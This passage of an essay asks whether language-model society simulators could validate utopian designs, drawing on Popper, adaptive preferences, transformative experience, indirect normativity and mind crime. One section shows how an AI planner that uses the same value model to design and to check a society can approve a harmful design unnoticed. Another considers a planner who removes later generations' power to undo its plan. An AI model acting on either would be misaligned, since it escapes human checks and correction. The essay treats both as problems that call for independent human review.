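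History can provide tests of much larger changes. From 1949, two German states ran very different economic systems with populations that had recently shared one country. A simulator that started with the Germany of 1949 and correctly predicted how far the two economies had diverged by 1989 would have passed a test far closer to utopian engineering than any survey experiment. But the two states differed in more than their economic systems. The Soviet Union had removed factories from the east, the west received American aid, and millions of people moved west before the Berlin Wall went up. The training data of any current language model also includes accounts of what happened. Developers could train a model only on text from before 1949, but they would have much less text.

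Historical cases are therefore more useful for ruling out bad simulators than for confirming good ones. They also cover only what governments have tried. The top rate of American income tax was above 90% for most of the 1950s, but it applied only to very high incomes, so we can learn little from it about what ordinary workers would do at 80%.

If a simulator's owner publishes each forecast before anyone knows the result, the result cannot have been in the model's training data, and the builders cannot quietly retune the model to match it. A long record of correct forecasts can then be strong evidence that the simulator is accurate. A simulator that was wrong 3% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of making 100 correct forecasts in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048).

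That reasoning applies only to forecasts of the same kind, so the record would be more useful if it covered reforms of many sizes in many countries. If the simulator's errors did not grow with the size of the reform, a planner would have some grounds for trusting its forecast for a reform slightly larger than any in the record. But large reforms are rare and their results take years to appear, so the record of them would grow slowly.

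### Simulating and trying in stages

A government can combine simulation with real trials, so that each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes the clearest example so far, a small project that involved more than a year of work with an American university's emergency-planning team.

The group began by simulating 100 agents discussing a campus lockdown online. The officials worried about misinformation in emergencies, but they rejected the simulation because nobody could check it against the real discussion, much of which would happen in private channels they could not see. The group switched to simulating an evacuation of the university's graduation ceremony, which takes place publicly every year.

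A version with 500 agents left out so much that the officials immediately began listing what was missing, including people with disabilities and the volunteers who direct the crowd. In the next version, 3,000 agents evacuated a realistic stadium because of severe weather. Crowds collided well before they reached the exits, and the officials used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers.

In May 2025 the researchers watched the real ceremony and saw that more than half the people there were family and friends. The worst congestion arose where students went to find them, but the simulation contained no families. The researchers rebuilt it with nearly 13,000 agents, and the officials judged that an ordinary departure in the new version looked like the ones they knew.

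The group waited until then to use the simulation to compare plans for storms and bomb threats. Moving the volunteers, one of the officials' main ideas, made little difference. In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time for 80% of the crowd to leave by 23%. An official suggested a different exit, behind the stage, but it was less effective in the simulation. The university sent the north-west exit proposal for a feasibility review and adopted two others, one on how volunteers should guide people and one on having different procedures for different emergencies.

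The real ceremony exposed an error that better agents alone would not have fixed, and the simulation let the officials try exits without endangering anybody. Li and colleagues call the process a "trust bootstrap", in which people check a simulation on ordinary events and then extend their trust to unusual ones. That extension is the weak point, because the officials' check covered seats, aisles and people strolling out to meet their parents, but not what people do when they are afraid. The researchers had also added the families after watching the ceremony, so the later match was partly due to tuning, in Oreskes and colleagues' sense. The next ceremony would be a better test. No emergency occurred, so nobody knows whether the new procedures would save lives.

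*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gave five emergency planners a 12,278-agent version that they could change while it ran. The planners used it to compare alternatives and find weaknesses they had overlooked, rather than to forecast. Oreskes and colleagues likewise concluded that models are mainly useful for guiding further study. A simulation can give someone the idea of opening a gate even if its predicted 23% is wrong, as long as someone then checks the gate.

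The government could take the same approach in the tax example by publishing the forecasts of models A and B for a 50% tax and then trying that rate in one region. Model A predicts average earnings of £37,500 and model B predicts £36,000. If earnings vary between workers with a standard deviation of £30,000, a sample of about 1,600 would make this difference twice the standard error. At 45% the predictions differ by only £469, and the government would need about ten times as many workers to tell the models apart. Simulation can therefore help to choose the trial as well as the design, by showing where plausible models disagree enough for a real test to be informative.

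If the result favoured model A, the government could refit the models and move to 55%. It should also decide beforehand what result would make it stop. But the third model, in which half the workers emigrate once the rate passes 60%, would have looked just like model A at every stage until then. Smaller steps would limit how far the government went past such a threshold, but would not warn of it.

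Some changes cannot be made in stages. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in 1967, because it could not let a tenth of its drivers switch first. It had examples, though, in neighbouring countries that already drove on the right. A planner whose design has no precedent and cannot be introduced in stages could still try it in one small community, but would have to rely on the simulator alone to predict what happens when a whole country adopts it.

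## Whether life in the simulated society is good

Even if a simulator passed every test and correctly predicted what would happen under a new constitution, somebody would still have to decide whether that outcome is good. The score would be the only one of the simulator's four parts still in doubt.

Predictions about what would happen in a simulated society cannot by themselves establish how good life there is. Popper pointed out in *Utopia and Violence* that no amount of physics can show a scientist that it is right to build a plough or an atomic bomb.

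### What people say, what they choose and how they score

A planner might simulate a society in which a public agency gives every adult a home and a job but decides where each person lives and works. After 40 simulated years, the planner could ask the citizens whether they are satisfied, watch what they choose, or calculate a welfare score from facts such as their health and income.

Suppose 92% of the citizens of a simulated society say they are satisfied. In a real country, some people might say this out of fear. A planner with a simulator could pause the run, interview the citizens in private and then delete the interviews, so that nobody in the society ever learned of them. But honest answers can mislead too. A woman who has never had any say over her work may rate her life 8 out of 10 because nobody she knows has any say either, while someone used to choosing jobs might give the same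 life a 4.

People's choices don't fully show whether they like their society, though choices can seem more reliable than words because they require giving something up. The planner could open the simulated border and count how many people leave. If only 3% do, the rest may like the place, or they may not want to lose their friends and their language. People can also choose only among the options open to them individually. If every family pays for private tutoring because the others do, all of them might prefer a society without tutors, but their purchases won't show it.

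A welfare score does not depend on people's opinions of their own lives, but the planner must decide what it includes and how much each item counts. Suppose two designs have the following scores out of 100 for health and for freedom to choose one's work.

| Design | Health | Freedom | Average with equal weights | Average if health counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency assigns jobs | 90 | 40 | 65 | 75 |
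| People find their own jobs | 60 | 80 | 70 | 66 |

The society with assigned jobs scores higher whenever health counts for more than about 57% of the total. The planner cannot determine from predictions about either society whether health should count for that much.

The worst designs are easier to judge. All three methods would detect a famine, because people would complain, try to leave and lose weight. This supports Popper's advice to fight misery rather than pursue happiness. He argued that people who suffer can describe what is wrong, whereas we know ideal societies only from the dreams of poets and prophets.

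Searching for the design with the least misery would be dangerous. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that if only reducing suffering mattered, a ruler should painlessly kill everyone. The search would likewise choose a society with no people, because it would have no misery. A planner could instead use misery only to rule out designs, but would then need another way to choose among the rest.

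### Preferences that adjust to the design

The choice is especially hard when a design changes the people who judge it. The social theorist Jon Elster analysed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stopped wanting them only because he could not have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Yet if welfare means getting what one wants, he loses nothing by going without them. Elster calls wants that adjust to what is possible "adaptive preferences". He argues that if people's wants adjusted without limit, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, and their satisfaction would give a planner no guidance.

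The economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring wellbeing by happiness because people can adapt to hardship. He thought that even a hungry, ill and homeless person could score high on happiness by learning to want little, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts).

A search for high satisfaction could exploit this. Suppose that

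satisfaction = what people have − what they expect,

and that people's housing rates 6 while they expect 8, so their satisfaction is −2. The planner can raise it to 0 by building better homes or by teaching children to expect worse ones, and the teaching is probably cheaper. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a state that conditions children to like the work it will give them, and most of its citizens say they are happy.

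Popper pointed out in *The Poverty of Historicism* that planners who reshape people to fit the plan remove any test of its success. If people dislike the new society, the planners can reply that those people are not yet fit to live in it.

A critic can make the opposite mistake by treating all approval as a sign of conditioning, in which case no design could pass. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose work Robeyns discusses, describes several ways that observers wrongly see adaptation. They may mistake a lack of options for an adapted preference, or overlook that someone gave up one good thing to get another. They may also fail to recognise a good life in a class or culture other than their own. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. It distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by the person's own appraisal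 of them. That test is less useful here, because the design may also have shaped the standards people use to appraise their preferences.

A simulator could help a planner apply Khader's own definition of an adaptive preference. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and is one we do not think the person would have formed in better conditions. Real people grow up only once, so nobody can test the last condition directly. But a planner could raise the same simulated child in a hundred settings. If she wanted an assigned job only where the state punished people for choosing their own, her preference would look like a product of the punishment. If she often wanted one even where choosing was easy, the planner should take her preference more seriously. The planner would still have to decide which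 settings are good for flourishing. Khader limits flourishing to basic needs because cultures agree more about those.

The evidence from real societies is mixed on whether people adapt to deprivation. Robeyns reports that Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed in education at sixteen, even when they had the opportunity. But David Clark reviewed the evidence on poorer countries and found only limited support for this idea. A planner therefore cannot assume either that citizens will come to like whatever they are given or that their approval means nothing.

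### Lives that outsiders may be unable to judge

If residents may be biased, the planner could show the simulation to outsiders and ask them to judge it. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are impossible to judge in advance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who has never eaten durian. They can read that it smells like dead rats and still not know how it tastes or whether they would enjoy it. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not otherwise have known and changes what they care about. Her main example is having a child. Growing up in a society without families or private property might also be transformative.

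According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people need to give each possible outcome a value to choose rationally between two options. They may not be able to do this for a life they cannot imagine, and if living it would change their values, it is unclear whether they should judge it by their old values or their new ones.

Critics reply that new experiences are rarely completely new. Someone who has brought up a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent, and someone who has eaten red and green grapes can guess what yellow ones are like. People who have lived in a monastery or served in an army likewise know something about life with little property.

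Another reply imagines a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, although nobody can describe it. Looking is still rational, because other people's reports show that the experience is good. A simulator could provide millions of such reports about a new society. Paul answers that people who rely on them are not choosing authentically, because the values are not their own. That worry is serious for someone deciding whether to have a child, but it matters less to a planner, who is choosing for other people anyway and has good reason to use those people's values.

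The planner also has to know which reports to use. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives a similar example about childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one cannot rely on the 50% figure. Similarly, 90% of the people born into a new society might like it, but only 20% of those who were already adults when it began and lost their homes or businesses. The adults who vote on the plan should therefore use the 20% figure.

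A simulator could also create judges who know both societies. John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* that people who have experienced two pleasures are the best judges of which is better. A planner could let simulated copies of today's citizens spend 20 years in each society, with half starting in the old one and half in the new one to control for order. If both halves preferred the same society, this would be stronger evidence than a survey of people who knew only one.

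After 20 years in the simulated society, a simulated copy of a person may no longer hold the original person's values. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will destroy his ideals. He tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses them. The young man would not accept his older self's contentment as evidence that wealth had been good for him.

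### Whose verdict counts

Well-informed judges can still disagree. Suppose a simulator predicts how people would rate two designs out of 10.

| Design | Rating by today's citizens | Rating by people raised in it |
|---|---|---|
| A, similar to the present society | 6 | 8 |
| B, very different from it | 3 | 9 |

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has a method for changing preferences within one person's life, which is to take a weighted average of the values the person holds at different times. A planner could apply it to generations. If today's citizens have a weight of *w*, the designs' values are

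A: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

B: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*.

Design A ranks higher if *w* is more than a quarter, and design B if it is less. Today's citizens have a claim to a large weight because they will bear the burden of the change. People raised in the new society also have a claim because they will live in it for longer. But if only their verdict counted, the choice of design would also determine who judges it.

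Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats people's future selves as if they were strangers. This matters less for a society, since most of the people raised under the design will not be the ones who chose it. Paul also objects that ratings by such different people may not be comparable. If people raised in design B give high marks easily, their 9 may mean no more than someone else's 7, and design A would then score higher whatever the weight.

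People's judgment of whether life in the society is good may also change over the generations it takes to carry out a utopian plan. Popper thought the only way to keep the original aim was violence, which for him included propaganda and the suppression of criticism.

A perfect simulator would at least let the planner see how people's wishes will change. Suppose today's citizens want secure jobs, but the simulator predicts that after 30 years of job security most people will want shorter hours instead. The planner could design for shorter hours from the start, but today's citizens would then have to build something they do not want. Even a planner who knows both present and future wishes has to decide whose should count.

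### One model as designer and examiner

An AI planner might try to settle these questions with a learned model of human values. Its developers could train the model on people's judgements about many situations until it predicted new judgements well, then use it to score designs.

If the planner also uses that model to check the winning design, the argument becomes circular. Let *V*(*d*) be how good a design *d* really is and *M*(*d*) be the model's score for it. The search chooses the design with the highest *M*(*d*), so checking the chosen design with the same model will give a high score whatever *V*(*d*) is.

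For example, suppose that putting cameras in every home would add 8 points to a society's real value by reducing crime and take away 10 by destroying privacy, for a net value of −2. If the model's training examples included nothing about privacy at home, it may score the design at +8. The design then wins the search and scores +8 again in the final check. Running more simulations would not expose the mistake, because the cameras would reduce crime exactly as predicted. The error here is in the model's scoring, whereas the overrated designs discussed earlier won because the simulator mispredicted their results.

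The circularity can be hard to notice if the same AI also generates the simulated citizens. If the AI gives little weight to privacy, the citizens may never complain about the cameras. Officials who interviewed a thousand of them would think they had a thousand independent opinions, when they had consulted the same model again.

To find such an error, the planner needs judgements from another source. Real people could inspect the design, or another team could build a model from different people's judgements. Developers can also test a model of values on familiar cases by comparing its judgements with those of real people. But a model that does well on familiar cases may still be wrong about a new kind of society, and the same is true of models that make factual predictions.

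A historical test would be harder to pass. Developers could train a model only on texts written before 1750 and see whether it came to condemn slavery after learning more about the lives of enslaved people. Passing would show that the model could go beyond the common opinions of its time. But the developers would be judging its answers by today's moral views, and nobody yet knows the right answers to the moral questions people will face in 2300.

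People also disagree about what would make a model of values wrong. Some think there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, in which case the model could be wrong even if everyone agreed with it. Others think the answers to moral questions depend on what people would accept after enough reflection, so checking the model would require finding out what that is.

### Letting simulated people deliberate

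Simulated people might be able to do some of that reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help him should give him box B. "Coherent" means that the AI should act only where different people's improved wishes agree.

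The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. The developers specify a procedure for finding out what is good instead of writing it down themselves. In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a version in mathematical terms. Data about a particular person would define a model of that person's mind. This simulated person would have enormous computing power and plenty of time to study, consult copies of themselves and build a community of thinkers. At the end, they would write down a function for scoring outcomes, which the AI would aim to maximise. The AI could try to work out the result without running the whole process, much as mathematicians prove facts about numbers too large to write down.

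Deliberation within the simulated community could correct errors that a fixed model of values would keep. Someone might realise that cameras in homes destroy privacy, even if nobody had thought of this at the start. But the planner would still need evidence that the community's conclusions were good.

One possible check is to run many separate deliberations and see whether they agree. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 why agreement can be strong evidence. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But simulated people who run on the same language model do not make independent errors. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did. A thousand groups of such twins might all wrongly recommend a society that depends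 on trust, because they all trust others more than real people do.

Developers could also compare simulated deliberation with real deliberation. In 2016 and 2017, the 99 members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends hearing evidence about abortion and discussing it. A useful test would be whether a simulator could correctly predict how members of new assemblies would change their minds. But Christiano's simulated community might deliberate for thousands of years, and there is no real case to compare that with. Its members might become wiser over that time, or they might talk one another into something absurd.

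The deliberators could explain their reasons, so real people would not have to take the conclusion on trust. This would work well if each step were easy to check, but people can find a bad argument convincing, especially from someone much better at arguing than they are. Yudkowsky considered having a human "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and could veto it but not change it. A veto could stop a disaster, but the judge might reject a good society because it was too unfamiliar to appreciate.

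Even successful deliberation might not produce a blueprint. People with improved wishes may agree that nobody should starve but disagree about religion, family life or how much to work. If the AI acted only where they agreed, it might do little more than remove the evils that Popper wanted reformers to attack.

### Whether failed societies would have victims

The people in these simulations would need to be realistic enough to show what life in a new society would be like. Today's generative agents provide only weak evidence about that. One of them may write that it is lonely because its training text contains many sentences by lonely people. A much more faithful copy of a person would provide better evidence, but it might actually feel lonely. If so, simulation would lose one of its main advantages over real experiments, which is that failed designs don't hurt anyone.

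Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to study human psychology and then destroys them. A society simulator could also cause harm on a large scale. Running 1,000 designs for a country of 10 million people would involve 10 billion simulated lives, more than all the people now alive. If a tenth of the designs failed badly, 1 billion simulated people would live through the failures. Even if the chance that they were conscious were only 5%, the expected number of victims would be 50 million. Ending a run might also amount to killing everyone in it, unless the planner saved the simulation and continued it later.

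Whether such people could be conscious is one of the main disputes in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind work together, not on what they are made of, so a computer that reproduced the right organisation could be conscious. David Chalmers defends this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's brain cells, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish suddenly with one chip or fade while the person sincerely said that nothing had changed, and Chalmers finds both implausible.

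John Searle argued that a simulation of a process is not the process itself. A simulated storm does not make anyone wet, and a simulated brain might likewise not produce consciousness, because consciousness could depend on the brain's biology. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes does reproduce them. A simulated calculator really calculates, and consciousness may be like calculation in this respect.

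Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. It implies that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated an entire brain perfectly. A computer with a different physical structure might have more.

If Searle or Tononi is right, a planner could get the benefits of a perfect simulation without making anyone suffer, at least on ordinary computers. A copy would say it was miserable whenever the original person would have been, but it would feel nothing. If the functionalists are right, the copy's misery could be as real as anyone's, and nobody has found a way to settle which view is correct.

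Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI could avoid harming simulated people without a complete theory of consciousness. It would run only programs that pass a test he called a nonperson predicate, which may reject harmless programs but must never approve one that is a person. A spreadsheet of average wages should pass and a detailed copy of a human brain should not. Many useful simulations would fall in between, and a sufficiently cautious test might reject every simulation good enough to answer the planner's questions.

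A model may be able to predict behaviour without creating any experience. Chetty and colleagues predicted people's earnings from tax records without simulating their minds. A more advanced model might predict what people would say, what they would do and how their stress hormones would change, without reproducing whatever makes them feel stressed. The planner could then infer how real people would feel from these signs, just as we infer each other's feelings from words and behaviour.

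A model that predicts people's reactions without being conscious is most plausible for familiar situations, where it can learn from records of how people reacted. To predict reactions to a life that nobody has lived, a model might have to reproduce more of what happens in a person's mind. Nobody knows how much more, so nobody knows whether a model could predict those reactions well without becoming conscious.

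A planner could reduce the risk by using crude models to reject most designs and detailed models to test only the few that remain. The planner could also stop a run at the first sign of serious misery, but would then never learn whether the society would have recovered. Making the simulated people unable to feel pain would not help much, because they might then behave differently from real people.

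### Consent and the three preconditions

Nobody can ask simulated people for consent before they exist. The participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed to take part, but if their simulated copies could suffer, each participant would have been agreeing to someone else's suffering. Real citizens can at least vote on a plan, though their children and grandchildren cannot.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) discuss consent and accountability for simulations of existing populations. In their example, a government could use an accurate simulation of immigrants' behaviour to design better housing and health services or to find the most effective way of deporting people, and greater accuracy would help with either aim. They therefore propose three preconditions for using simulations built from language-model agents in important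 decisions.

Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because data about these groups partly reflect how institutions have treated them. For example, if police search one neighbourhood much more often than another, they may make more arrests there even if crime is equally common in both. A simulation that reproduced the arrest figures would appear accurate. If officials then used it to justify more searches, the old policy would seem to have scientific support, and later modellers might use the same figures to check their own simulations.

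Luo and colleagues want developers to gather data with the affected communities, check simulations against those communities' own accounts, and disclose the differences within each group that the model cannot capture. If developers cannot do this for a group, the official record should state prominently that the simulation does not apply to that group.

The second precondition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, not just comment on finished results. Their involvement in choosing outcomes matters because that choice largely determines which policies look successful. They should also help validate the model, receive the results in plain language and be able to formally dispute how officials interpret them.

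Luo and colleagues would count any difference between the model's results and a community's account as a failure of the model. This seems too strict, because people can be wrong about their own communities, members of one community often disagree, and adaptive preferences may affect what they report. A more modest rule would require developers to investigate every such difference and publish what they find.

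The third precondition is accountability. When a policy based on a simulation goes wrong, the developer, the agency that ordered the simulation and the politician who used it can blame one another. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name who made each important choice, including who selected the scenarios and who validated the model. In the United States, people who challenge a policy as discriminatory need to trace it to someone's decision. Those affected should also have a formal way to contest the simulation and its use.

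They add that whoever orders a simulation should not control its validation. This could help with the circularity problem, but only if the independent team also took its value judgements from an independent source. A new team using the same model of human values would probably approve the cameras too.

Luo and colleagues argue from principle and do not test whether the preconditions prevent harm. Meeting the preconditions would also be slow and expensive. They expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, partly because AI is unpopular with voters, and think this leaves time to establish rules before bad habits form.

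The preconditions are harder to apply to a society that does not exist yet, because its future members cannot help design the simulation or check it against their experience. They could take part only by changing the society once they live in it. Cornelissen explains that Popper defined democracies as governments that people can remove without bloodshed. A new constitution could preserve that power, but a planner who felt certain of having the right score would have a reason to leave the power out, since later generations might vote to undo the design.
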